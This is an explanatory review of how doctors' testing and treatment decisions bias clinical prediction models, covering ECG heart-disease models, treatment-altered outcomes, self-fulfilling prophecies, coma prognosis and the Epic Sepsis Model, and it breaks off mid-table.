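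The model in this example is correct about the patients it learned from. Schubert and colleagues make the same point with a simulation in which they calculate the ideal risk scores for tested patients directly, without fitting a model. When testing depended strongly on symptoms the ECG does not capture, the ideal score's AUROC among untested patients fell below chance (0.5) once hidden disease made up about 35–40% of all cases, and was 0.38 when it made up 70%. When testing was random, the AUROC stayed above chance. A score for visible disease alone stayed above chance throughout.

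### ECG models applied to untested patients

Schubert and colleagues then looked for this pattern in real patients from the emergency department of an urban academic hospital. They compared 2,437 visits that led to catheterisation within ten days with 65,854 that led to neither catheterisation nor a stress test, which monitors the heart under exertion. They further trained three ECG foundation models, networks already trained on large collections of ECGs, to predict which catheterised patients would get a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. These treatments served as the label for acute coronary syndrome.

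Among catheterised patients, the three models had AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770. Untested patients have no angiogram to compare predictions with, so the researchers used major adverse cardiac events in the next 30 days, which include heart damage, dangerous heart rhythms and death. On this outcome, the AUROCs were 0.381, 0.422 and 0.478, all worse than chance. The models also did worse than chance at predicting death alone.

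In a second experiment, Schubert and colleagues varied the label. They trained models on 14,367 ECGs from a hospital in Chongqing, China. Every patient in this dataset had an angiogram, and the records distinguished between forms of the disease. They evaluated each model on other Chongqing patients and then on the untested patients from the first hospital.

| Label used in training | AUROC for that label in Chongqing | AUROC for cardiac events among untested patients |
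|---|---|---|
| Heart attack with the classic ECG pattern (STEMI) | 0.908 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack from an acutely blocked artery (OMI) | 0.866 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack without the classic pattern (NSTEMI) | 0.737 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina | 0.618 | 0.310 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.648 | 0.517 |

Unstable angina is reduced blood flow to the heart without detectable death of heart muscle, and it often leaves no trace on an ECG. Among untested patients, 34.3% of those the unstable angina model placed in the lowest-risk tenth had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7% of those in the highest-risk tenth. For the model trained on blocked arteries, the rate rose from 2.7% in the lowest tenth to 30.5% in the highest. The model trained on the broad diagnosis seems to have learned both patterns. Events were common in both its lowest-risk and highest-risk groups, so overall it did hardly better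 than chance.

These results fit the theory well, but they don't isolate the mechanism. In the first experiment, both the patients and the outcome changed between the two tests. Doctors give stents and bypasses to patients they consider fit enough. A frail patient with a badly abnormal ECG might be unlikely to get a stent and quite likely to die within a month, so a model that predicts stents could rank such patients too low even if no disease went undiagnosed. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that cardiac events are an imperfect stand-in for missed disease, because some missed disease causes no event and some events have other causes.

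The unstable angina result may also have a simpler explanation. The patients without unstable angina in Chongqing included people having heart attacks, whose ECGs were often clearly abnormal. If the model's negative examples included these patients, it could learn that a normal-looking ECG points to unstable angina just by distinguishing unstable angina from heart attacks. The model's ranking of cardiac events was already below chance among catheterised patients at the first hospital, with an AUROC of 0.402. Moving from tested to untested patients therefore can't fully explain the poor ranking, although the AUROC did fall further, to 0.310.

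### Finding over-testing and under-testing

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, had used untested patients' later outcomes differently, to find out whether doctors were testing the right people for heart attack. They studied 246,265 emergency visits at a large US hospital. Doctors ordered a stress test or catheterisation after 2.9% of the visits, and 14.6% of the tested patients got a stent or bypass. The researchers trained a model to predict whether testing would lead to treatment, using 16,405 variables available at the start of the visit. They then sorted patients who were not in the training data by predicted risk.

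Over-testing was the easier problem to study because tested patients have results. In the lowest-risk tenth of tested patients, about 1% went on to treatment, compared with 55% in the highest-risk tenth. Testing cost an average of $89,714 per year of life gained, which is below the commonly used limit of $150,000. But 62% of tests were wasteful by that standard, costing more than $150,000 per year of life gained.

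To find under-testing, Mullainathan and Obermeyer needed to know about patients who had no test results. Doctors tested only 38.3% of patients in the highest-risk fifth, but they might have had good reasons not to test the others. The model's predictions couldn't show whether they did. Taken at face value, the predictions implied 2,738 positive tests among high-risk untested patients, which the researchers considered implausible because doctors had found only 266 positives in the entire held-out sample. Where ECGs were available, the researchers added them to the model, and predicted risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients. The doctors had evidently been using information that the original model lacked.

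The researchers used the model only to choose groups of patients, then looked at what happened to them. In the highest-risk group of untested patients, 15.6% had a major cardiac event within 30 days. Clinical decision rules recommend considering a test when this risk reaches about 2%.

Doctors seem never to have suspected a heart problem in many of the high-risk untested patients. If they had suspected one but thought the patient too frail for invasive treatment, they would still have ordered an ECG and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, since both are cheap and help with other care. But among the high-risk untested patients with no ECG, 4.3% had a cardiac event, and among those with no troponin test, 6.6% did.

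The strongest evidence comes from comparing shifts. Some triage teams send more patients for testing than others, and a patient's team depends largely on when they arrive. Across all patients, arriving during a high-testing shift made no clear difference to survival. But in the highest-risk fifth, one-year mortality was about 2.5 percentage points (roughly a third) lower for patients who arrived during the highest-testing shifts than for those who arrived during the lowest-testing ones.

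This comparison is valid only if the shifts differ in no way other than testing that affects survival. The mix of patients was similar across shifts, and only high-risk patients benefited, which makes a general difference in quality of care less likely. The method also can't assess patients whom no shift would test. The amount of under-testing is very uncertain. The researchers' estimates of how many more patients doctors should test range from 15.6% to 99.5% of the number they already test.

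Mullainathan and Obermeyer's model ranked untested patients in the right order, unlike the three ECG models. It had many more inputs, including the main symptom, so its inputs covered more of what the doctors knew. It also used predictions of cardiac events learned from untested patients, so it didn't depend on test results alone.

Untested patients also had far fewer cardiac events within 30 days in the earlier study (1.1%) than in the ECG study (12.7%). Mullainathan and Obermeyer excluded people whose records showed heart damage by the end of the visit, because they assumed a doctor had noticed the damage and decided against testing. The ECG study's untested group may include more of these patients, which would make its cardiac events a less reliable sign of missed disease.

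### Remedies and their assumptions

Schubert and colleagues' main advice is to train on a target that the input can reveal, such as a blocked artery for a model that reads ECGs. In their worked example, a model trained only on visible disease would predict 5% for a normal ECG and 35% for an abnormal one. These predictions are in the right order, but both are 10 percentage points too low because they leave out hidden disease. A hospital could use this model to find patients who need an urgent angiogram, but a low score would not be a reason to send someone home. Training this way also requires labels that separate the visible forms of the disease from the hidden ones. If a doctor wants to predict the whole disease, the alternative is to give the model the missing information, such as symptoms and blood tests.

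Another remedy is to weight tested patients by their chance of being tested. If doctors test one in ten patients of a certain kind, each tested patient of that kind counts as ten. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, apply this to measuring performance. With *m*ᵢ as the score for the model's prediction on patient *i*, and *p*ᵢ as the probability of testing that patient, the weighted estimate is

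Σ (*m*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ) ÷ Σ (1/*p*ᵢ),

summed over tested patients. In their simulations, a model with a true AUROC of 0.84 appeared to score 0.68 when testing favoured patients who were hard to classify, and 0.91 when it favoured easy ones. Weighting brought both figures back to 0.84.

This works only if the testing probabilities are right, and for the ECG models they would have to reflect the symptoms that prompted testing. In the worked example, doctors test 18% of patients with a normal ECG. If developers know only the ECG, they give all of these tested patients the same weight, so half of the weighted group still has hidden disease. If the developers somehow knew the true probabilities, 0.9 with hidden disease and 0.1 without, they would weight each tested patient by (1 − *p*)/*p* to represent the untested patients. This weight is 1/9 for the 90 with hidden disease and 9 for the 90 without. The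 weighted totals are 10 and 810, which equal the numbers of untested patients with and without hidden disease.

Schubert and colleagues got the same result in their simulation. Weighting by the ECG alone left the AUROC among untested patients at 0.378, while weighting by the true testing probabilities raised it to 0.638. Training on visible disease without weights also gave 0.638, though the model's predicted probabilities were less accurate.

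*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything the doctors knew. One difficulty is that if doctors never test a certain kind of patient, there are no tested patients of that kind to give extra weight to.

Hospitals can get around the unknown probabilities by randomising some of the decisions. Corbin and colleagues simulated an alert that advises doctors against ordering a blood test when the model is confident of the result. The alert removes easy cases from the data, so the model's measured AUROC can fall by up to 20% even though the model hasn't changed. They propose withholding the alert at random, for example 5% of the time, and counting each of those results 20 times. This recovered the true AUROC, although the estimates became less precise as the share of withheld alerts fell.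 Randomising a routine blood test is easy to defend, but randomising catheterisation would expose some people to radiation and a risk of stroke for no benefit. For such tests, differences between shifts may be the closest substitute for randomisation.

*Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2023) uses outside knowledge instead. If researchers know how common a disease is and how many cases testing found, they can work out how many remain. In the worked example, 100 of the 1,000 patients with a normal ECG have hidden disease and doctors found 90 of them, which leaves 10 among the 820 untested. Researchers usually know the prevalence for a whole population but not for each type of ECG, so Balachandar and colleagues build the population prevalence into a statistical model of both disease and testing. They also assume that some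 characteristics affect testing only through risk. For example, height might not change a woman's chance of a mammogram once her cancer risk is taken into account.

The researchers tried this on 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large health research database. About half had a mammogram in the following ten years, and 3% of those were diagnosed with breast cancer. The researchers set overall prevalence at 2%, which implies roughly 1% among the untested women. Without this constraint, the model's estimate of cancer risk rose and then fell with age, contrary to what epidemiologists have found. This false pattern arose because women who have a mammogram when young tend to be at unusually high risk.

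Balachandar and colleagues checked the model on untested women who returned for a later visit. In the fifth with the highest predicted risk, 4.1% had developed cancer by then, compared with 1.6% in the lowest fifth. The AUROC was 0.63, modest but similar to that of established breast cancer models. The women who came back may differ from those who didn't, so this check covers only part of the population for whom the model is meant.

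D'Amour (2025) describes the general difficulty in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*: the data for judging a new system come from the same human decisions that the system is supposed to improve. Following untested patients through death registers and later hospital records partly avoids this problem, because a death enters the register whether or not a doctor suspected heart disease. Non-fatal heart attacks are harder to count. Mullainathan and Obermeyer could see one only if the patient returned to the same health system, so their figures may understate how often untested patients came to harm.

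## Outcomes altered by treatment

Even when every patient's outcome is recorded, treatment may have changed it. A woman who takes a statin and avoids a heart attack gets the same label as a woman who was never going to have one. A model trained on such records learns how patients fared under the treatment policy of the time, meaning the written or habitual rule for who received treatment. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin needs to know what would happen to the patient with the drug and without it, and the model estimates neither.

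### Risk under current care

Doctors in UK primary care use QRISK3, a model that estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, to help decide who should start a statin. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) point out in *The risks of risk assessment* that the model's developers ignored statins that people started during the follow-up period. Suppose that out of 100 people with the same characteristics, 12 would develop cardiovascular disease without statins and 9 would with them. If two thirds of these people start statins soon after their assessment, about 10 will develop the disease, so a well-calibrated model gives each of them a risk of 10%. This understates their risk without statins and overstates their risk with them.

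Let *s*(*x*) be the share of patients with characteristics *x* who get the treatment. If treated and untreated patients are otherwise alike, the risk under current care is

*s*(*x*) × risk with treatment + [1 − *s*(*x*)] × risk without treatment.

This number changes when doctors treat more or fewer people, even if the disease and the drug stay the same. In the pneumonia data, *s* was 1 for hospital care, so the low risk for asthmatics did not measure their risk at home.

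Developers sometimes try to fix this by adding treatment to the inputs. The PREDICT model, built from the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand, includes an input for blood pressure drugs. For one woman who smokes, has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and takes these drugs, it predicts a five-year risk of cardiovascular disease of 11%. If a doctor changes only the entry for the drugs, the predicted risk drops to 8%. This is not a reason for her to stop taking them, because the difference is most likely due to confounding. Past episodes of high blood pressure lead doctors to prescribe the drugs and also raise a person's risk, but the model has no input for those episodes. A model trained only on people who don't take the drugs would predict roughly the same 8% for her, for the same reason.

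Some developers instead train only on treated patients. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models that predict outcomes for patients on ECMO, a treatment in which a machine takes over the work of the heart or lungs. All 58 studies used only patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

Another problem arises when a model's inputs include effects of the treatment or habit being studied. A model of covid-19 deaths among more than 17 million UK adults showed a lower risk for current smokers. But its inputs included respiratory disease, which smoking can cause, so part of smoking's harm was attributed to that disease. The researchers had warned against interpreting the result causally, but policymakers at first took it to mean that smoking was protective, and France almost left smokers out of its shielding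 policies.

Ordinary prediction models can still be useful. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, object to the claim that any non-causal model may be futile or harmful, because these models aim to predict an outcome, not to show what would change it. Their objection is fair when a family wants to know what to expect or a hospital is planning its staffing. Risk under current care can also be a reasonable guide to treatment if people at higher risk benefit more, as doctors expect with cholesterol-lowering drugs. Problems arise when a hospital uses the prediction to change who gets treated without anyone having checked that people at higher risk do benefit more.

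### How AUROC can rise while patients die

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this kind of use does harm that the usual tests miss. They call a model harmful for a group of patients if the group's expected outcome is worse under the new treatment policy than under the old one. They call it self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after deployment.

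The main example is a hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise giving it to fewer people. The hospital therefore builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with a good predicted outcome. Fast-growing tumours are more deadly, so patients who have them lose the treatment, even though these tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

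Suppose there are 100 patients in each group, with these invented survival rates:

| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours | Deaths | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 80% survive | 50% survive | 70 | 0.66 |
| Only slow-growing tumours get it | 80% survive | 30% survive | 90 | 0.75 |

The AUROC is the share of all pairs of one survivor and one patient who died that the model ranks correctly, with ties counted as half. At first there are 130 survivors and 70 deaths, which makes 9,100 pairs. The model ranks 4,000 pairs correctly, because the survivor had a slow tumour and the other patient a fast one. It ranks 1,000 the wrong way round, and in the remaining 4,100 both patients have the same score. The AUROC is (4,000 + 2,050) ÷ 9,100, or 0.66. Under the new policy there are 110 survivors and 90 deaths, and the same calculation gives (5,600 + 1,850) ÷ 9,900,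 or 0.75. The model looks better because the 20 additional deaths widened the gap in mortality between patients with fast and slow tumours.

The general result rests on strong assumptions. There is one yes-or-no characteristic, one treatment and one yes-or-no outcome. Before deployment, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards, treatment depends on whether the prediction is above a threshold, so one group gets it and the other doesn't. The mix of patients stays the same. Under these conditions, if the treatment helps both groups and the hospital reserves it for patients with a good predicted outcome, the AUROC can't fall, however accurate the model was on past data. Patients who lose the treatment do worse if the hospital used to treat everyone, and patients who gain it do better if the hospital used to treat no one. The AUROC goes up in both cases, so a hospital can't use it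 to determine whether patients were harmed or helped.

A useful model can also appear to fail. Suppose that 50% of a high-risk group and 20% of an equally large low-risk group have heart attacks when nobody gets a preventive drug. The AUROC is again 0.66. If doctors then give the drug to the high-risk group and that group's rate falls to 30%, the AUROC drops to 0.57. A hospital that monitored only AUROC might withdraw the model even though its use had prevented heart attacks. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this effect could partly explain poor results for deployed models, such as those from the external evaluation of the Epic sepsis alarm. Settling that question would require comparing patients' outcomes with and without the alarm.

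Calibration does better in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicts 50% survival for fast tumours and only 30% survive. But the model in the heart attack example is off by just as much because patients do better than predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for every kind of patient, either the treatment didn't change or the change had no effect on the outcome. This is because if half of a group survived under the old treatment and half survive under the new one, the switch didn't affect the group's survival.

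They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions. This is slightly overstated, because the proof covers only the predicted outcome. If radiotherapy did not affect the survival of patients with fast-growing tumours, a model that led doctors to withhold it would stay calibrated and still benefit those patients by sparing them the side effects. The definition of harm is similarly limited, since it includes lives lost but not side effects avoided.

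The paper uses simulations rather than patient data. Harmful models sometimes raised the AUROC by more than 0.1, and harm did not require the treatment to work very differently in the two groups. How often hospitals deploy such models is unknown, but doctors do withhold treatment from some people with a poor prognosis. For example, they use the Manchester score to avoid overtreating patients with small cell lung cancer whose predicted outcome is poor.

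### Feedback after deployment

Retraining a model on new data is the standard response when its performance changes, but it can make the problem worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The hospital's model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. When developers retrain the model on these deaths, the predicted chance falls to 0%. Meanwhile, ECMO may have improved enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital would have no way of noticing.

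Feedback can also make a model underestimate risk. If an alarm predicts dangerously low blood pressure and staff prevent it with fluids and steroids, the records show a high-risk patient who never developed it. A model retrained on those records could learn that such patients are at low risk.

Hospitals could avoid this by keeping the model from influencing some patients' care and retraining it only on those patients' records. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that affect what they predict, notes the ethical problem that these patients go without a treatment the model recommends so that developers can collect data.

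Self-fulfilling predictions are older than machine learning. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) discusses a coma patient whose doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support for that reason. The patient dies, and the prediction counts as correct whether or not the patient could have recovered. Since the records look the same in both cases, neither the doctors nor a model trained on their decisions gets a signal when the prediction is wrong.

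### Coma after cardiac arrest

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from patients in a coma after being resuscitated from cardiac arrest. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,391 such patients at one hospital. For 1,431 of them, nobody can know whether they would have recovered. Most of these died after doctors withdrew life support because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The rest died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and the researchers counted them in this group because doctors may have withheld some treatments.

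The researchers asked 38 international experts to review these cases and estimate each patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued. In 36.2% of cases, every expert who reviewed the patient put the chance below 1%. In 15.9% they all put it at 1% or more, and in the other 47.9% they disagreed. At least one expert therefore put the chance at 1% or more in 63.8% of cases, which is the study's headline figure. That figure depends partly on how many experts reviewed each case (usually three), because a larger group is more likely to include someone who puts the chance at 1% or more.

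The experts could recognise patients who recover. When the researchers included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing their outcomes, the typical estimate of these patients' chance of recovery was above 50%. But this doesn't show whether patients given a 2% chance recover 2% of the time. The experts also knew that the other patients had died, and had themselves trained in hospitals that withdraw life support.

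Developers training a model on such patients must decide how to handle the missing outcomes. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, compared ten methods using data from 2,676 patients, 1,650 of whom had died after doctors withdrew life support. The methods included leaving these patients out of training, counting them all as unable to recover, and giving each one the outcome of the most similar patient whose treatment had continued. Other methods used the experts' estimates, such as the average or the most optimistic one.

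The ten models performed almost identically on patients with known outcomes, with AUROCs between 0.921 and 0.927, but their predictions differed widely for patients whose life support had been withdrawn. Doctors often use a 1% chance of recovery as a threshold when deciding whether to continue life support. The model trained only on known outcomes put 30.1% of the patients whose life support had been withdrawn at or below that threshold, compared with 52.0% for the model built on the assumption that every withdrawal had been correct and 0.6% for the model trained on the most optimistic expert. For 323 patients (19.6%), at least one model predicted a chance of 1% or less while another predicted more than 10%. One patient's predicted chance was over 70% under one model and less than 5% under another.

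Recalibrating the models wouldn't resolve this, because they also rank patients differently and there are no outcomes to calibrate against. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that the choice between methods is arbitrary, and that developers should look for something else to predict that is both observable and useful to doctors.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) instead made the choice explicit. Of the 2,497 patients in the study, 1,429 had unknowable outcomes, 867 because doctors had withdrawn life support and 562 because of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Of the 1,068 patients with known outcomes, 726 recovered.

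They trained a neural network with the loss function

error on known outcomes + λ × squared gap from the experts' average estimate,

where the second term covers only the patients with unknowable outcomes. Raising λ pulls the model towards the experts. A separate weight made the model pay more attention to patients who were known not to have recovered. The researchers then tested the two kinds of patients separately. For known outcomes they used AUROC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for recovery, 0 for none), so lower is better. For unknowable outcomes they measured the average distance from the experts' estimate. The table also includes XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, trained with the experts' averages as labels.

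| Model | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Distance from experts, unknowable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Neural network, moderate pull towards experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Neural network, strong pull towards experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |
| XGBoost with experts' averages | 0.878 | 0.173 | 0.164 |

The AUROC barely changes, but the other two columns change a great deal. The network trained only on known outcomes differs from the experts by an average of 41 percentage points, mostly because it is much more optimistic. The network with the strongest pull agrees with them closely, but it gives low chances of recovery to many people who recovered. Giving every patient with a known outcome the same 68% chance, which is the share who recovered, would produce a Brier score of about 0.22, and even the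 moderate network does slightly worse.

Part of this trade-off probably comes from the inputs. The models used only basic facts such as age, heart rhythm and an early neurological examination, while the experts saw brain scans and recordings of brain activity. If two patients have the same inputs, but one recovered and the experts gave the other a 1% chance of recovery, the model must give both the same intermediate prediction. Better inputs might therefore reduce the trade-off. The extra weight on bad outcomes also lowers every prediction, as intended.

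Neither study can establish which model is right. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with experts does not guarantee accuracy, and all of these results come from one hospital's patients and one panel's estimates. The results show that a developer who reports only AUROC on known outcomes leaves out the patients for whom the prediction matters most. A prediction that is too low could end the life of someone who would have woken up, while one that is too high could lead to weeks of intensive care for someone who never will.

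### Prediction under intervention

The main proposed remedy is prediction under intervention, which estimates a patient's outcome under each treatment the doctor is considering. An ordinary model estimates E[*Y* | *x*], the average outcome of patients with characteristics *x* under whatever treatment they received. Prediction under intervention instead estimates E[*Y*(*a*) | *x*] for each option, where *Y*(*a*) is the outcome a patient would have under treatment *a*. For example, it might estimate a risk of 12% without a statin and 9% with one.

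To do this from hospital records, developers need to know which treatment each patient received and when, what happened afterwards, and every factor *c* that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. They can then compare treated and untreated patients who are alike in all these respects, and average the results:

E[*Y*(*a*) | *x*] = Σ P(*c* | *x*) × E[*Y* | treatment *a*, *x*, *c*],

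summed over the values of *c*.

For example, suppose 1,000 patients look identical in the records, but half of them are frail. With or without the treatment, 50% of the frail patients and 10% of the others will die. Doctors treat 20% of the frail patients and 80% of the others. Of the 500 treated patients, 90 die (18%), and of the 500 untreated patients, 210 die (42%), so the treatment seems to cut deaths by more than half. If the records included frailty, the formula would correctly give 30% both with and without the treatment. Without that information, the developer has only the 18% and 42%. Nothing in the data shows that these estimates are wrong, and adding more patients would make them more precise without correcting them.

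This is unmeasured confounding, the method's most serious weakness. *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* (Tjandra, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap for this kind of work, stresses that no one can verify from observational data that it is absent. Developers can calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn the result, and ask doctors whether such a factor is plausible. They can also test whether the method finds an effect for a fake treatment that they know has none.

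The method also needs overlap, which means that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment. One check is to train a model to predict who gets treated. If its predictions are almost perfect, doctors were following a nearly fixed rule, and few comparable patients received different treatments. The treatment must also be the same for everyone who receives it, since a result that mixes low and high doses applies to neither. One patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome, as it can when treating an infection stops it from spreading on a ward. Tjandra and colleagues recommend testing the results as hypotheses in trials.

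For some common drugs, developers can avoid much of the confounding by taking the treatment effect from randomised trials and fixing it in the model. In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that this method can count a drug's benefit twice when doctors use the model more than once for the same patient. Suppose a man with a systolic blood pressure of 140 has a 10% risk of cardiovascular disease, and a drug would cut it by a fifth, to 8%. He takes the drug and his blood pressure falls to 130. At his next visit, the model lowers its estimate of his risk because his blood pressure has fallen, then lowers it again because he takes the drug. If the drug works entirely through blood pressure, the model now estimates his risk at about 6.4%, when the correct figure is still 8%.

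Their solution is to keep entering the patient's blood pressure from before treatment. They tried this and several extensions on the records of 4 million people in the UK, and it removed the inconsistency without making the model worse at ranking patients. A version that handles several treatments at once was less well calibrated, but adding an ordinary prediction model for the first visit reduced the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 0.5 to 0.1 percentage points. This comparison uses outcomes under the treatment people actually received, so it can't confirm the predictions for treatments they didn't get. The approach also assumes that two ways of lowering blood pressure by the same amount, such as a drug and a diet, protect the heart equally well.

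### When a trial is needed

Randomised trials assign treatment by chance, so frail patients are about equally common in both groups whether or not anyone recorded frailty. Van Geloven and colleagues note that ordinary predictive methods can estimate outcomes under each treatment only from trial data. But most trials are too small to do this for many kinds of patients, and they exclude many of the patients doctors see. Medical records are a reasonable supplement when doctors wrote down why they chose each treatment. A trial is needed when a plausible unrecorded factor could reverse the conclusion, or when doctors have nearly always chosen the same treatment.

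Both problems arise in coma care. Schoeffer and colleagues report that doctors almost always withdrew life support from patients with certain clear signs of brain damage, and that the decisions also depended on things families said that nobody recorded. Withdrawing life support at random would be unethical, but records from countries where withdrawal is illegal or rare would help somewhat. Elmer and colleagues point out, however, that doctors there may still give less intensive treatment to patients they expect to die.

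Hospitals also need to know whether using a model helps patients, which is a separate question from whether a treatment does. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend cluster trials, which randomly assign some doctors or wards to use the model and compare outcomes for all patients in both groups. These trials would have revealed the harm in the radiotherapy example, because more patients would have died under the doctors who used the model. But they can take years, and Balcarcel and colleagues warn that a model may be out of date by the time the results are available.

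A cheaper option is to compare patients just above and just below the treatment threshold. If a hospital offers extra care to everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, patients at 19% and 21% are much alike except for the care they get, so the difference in their outcomes estimates the effect of that care. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this method to models that developers keep updating, by working out what score each patient would have had under the versions used for earlier patients. The estimate applies only to patients near the threshold, so in the radiotherapy example it would not cover those whose predicted survival was far below the cut-off.

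## Input variables in health records that reflect care rather than disease

Clinicians' decisions shape a model's inputs as well as its labels. An electronic health record partly records what staff did and didn't do, including which tests a doctor ordered and at what hour, which drugs a nurse gave, and which questions nobody asked. A model trained on such records can detect that a doctor was worried about a patient without detecting the reason.

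### Staff behaviour in the record

Hospitals routinely collect blood in the early morning so that results are ready for ward rounds three or four hours later. When blood is drawn at 11 p.m., it is more likely because a nurse or doctor was worried about the patient. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a 2024 review, warns that researchers can easily mistake these routines for biology. For example, later work found that staff testing the sicker patients more often explained at least part of a daily blood sugar cycle in critically ill patients that researchers had first attributed to the body clock.

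Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how well doctors' ordering of laboratory tests predicts patients' survival. They studied 272 common tests in all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year. For 233 of the tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with the patient's chance of survival, regardless of the result. They could compare timing with results for 174 tests, and for 118 of these the timing of the order predicted survival more accurately than the result did. Each comparison was between the timing and the result of the same test, so the finding doesn't mean that a model could do without laboratory values altogether.

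Sicker patients also tend to have more data in their records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services, grouping them by the scale anaesthetists use to grade general health. Patients in class 4, who have severe disease, had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as healthy patients in class 1, and medication orders on 6.85 times as many. A researcher who keeps only patients with plenty of data will therefore select an unusually sick group.

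Missing values carry information for the same reason. Statisticians call missingness informative when the absence of a value is related to the outcome. Suppose doctors order a lactate test, which can show that organs are short of oxygen, for the 100 sickest-looking of 1,000 patients. Of these 100, 20 die, compared with 9 of the other 900. A model whose only input is whether a doctor ordered the test can correctly assign a risk of 20% to the first group and 1% to the second.

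Now suppose the hospital starts testing everyone on arrival, while the patients and their diseases stay the same. The model assigns each of the 1,000 patients a 20% risk and so predicts 200 deaths, when 29 will occur. Replacing missing lactate values with the average is a common fix, but it may not prevent this error, because a flexible model can learn that patients with exactly that value were not tested.

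### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff of possible cases. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model used logistic regression to produce a score between 0 and 100 every 20 minutes, and Epic built it with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

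The sepsis model's inputs included antibiotics. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, often before the patient meets any formal definition of it. The model could therefore raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected the sepsis that the alert was meant to reveal.

Epic's sepsis label made this worse. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh, who helped evaluate the model at Michigan, said that Epic had in essence built it to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Cases that doctors missed were labelled healthy. Billing codes also depend on the cost of treatment. *Step-by-step causal analysis of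 EHRs to ground decision-making* reports that patients who receive albumin, an expensive fluid, are more likely to get a sepsis code, while among patients on cheaper fluids only the most severe cases get one.

Andrew Wong, Singh and others published their external validation in 2021, covering 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan. Of these, 2,552 involved sepsis under a definition close to the one US public health agencies use. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. Liu and colleagues cited this evaluation, in which the model missed about two thirds of sepsis cases. A patient who triggered an alert had a 12% chance of developing sepsis during the rest of the stay, so staff would have to assess about eight people to find one case. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* adds that the model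 flagged only 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an alert could most plausibly have helped.

*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, by Jercich, reports that Epic disputed the study. Singh said Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides had defined sepsis and its onset differently. That seems fair, but a hospital needs an alarm that finds the cases its staff have not yet recognised, and accuracy against Epic's label could not show that the model finds them.

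### Scoring the model before treatment began

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis. It took the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that staff were acting on a suspicion of sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Most evaluations include predictions up to the time the patient meets the criteria, so they still count many that the model made after a doctor had acted.

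The researchers gave each hospitalisation the highest score it reached by a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier. Sensitivity in the table is the share of sepsis cases whose score reached the alert threshold of six.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
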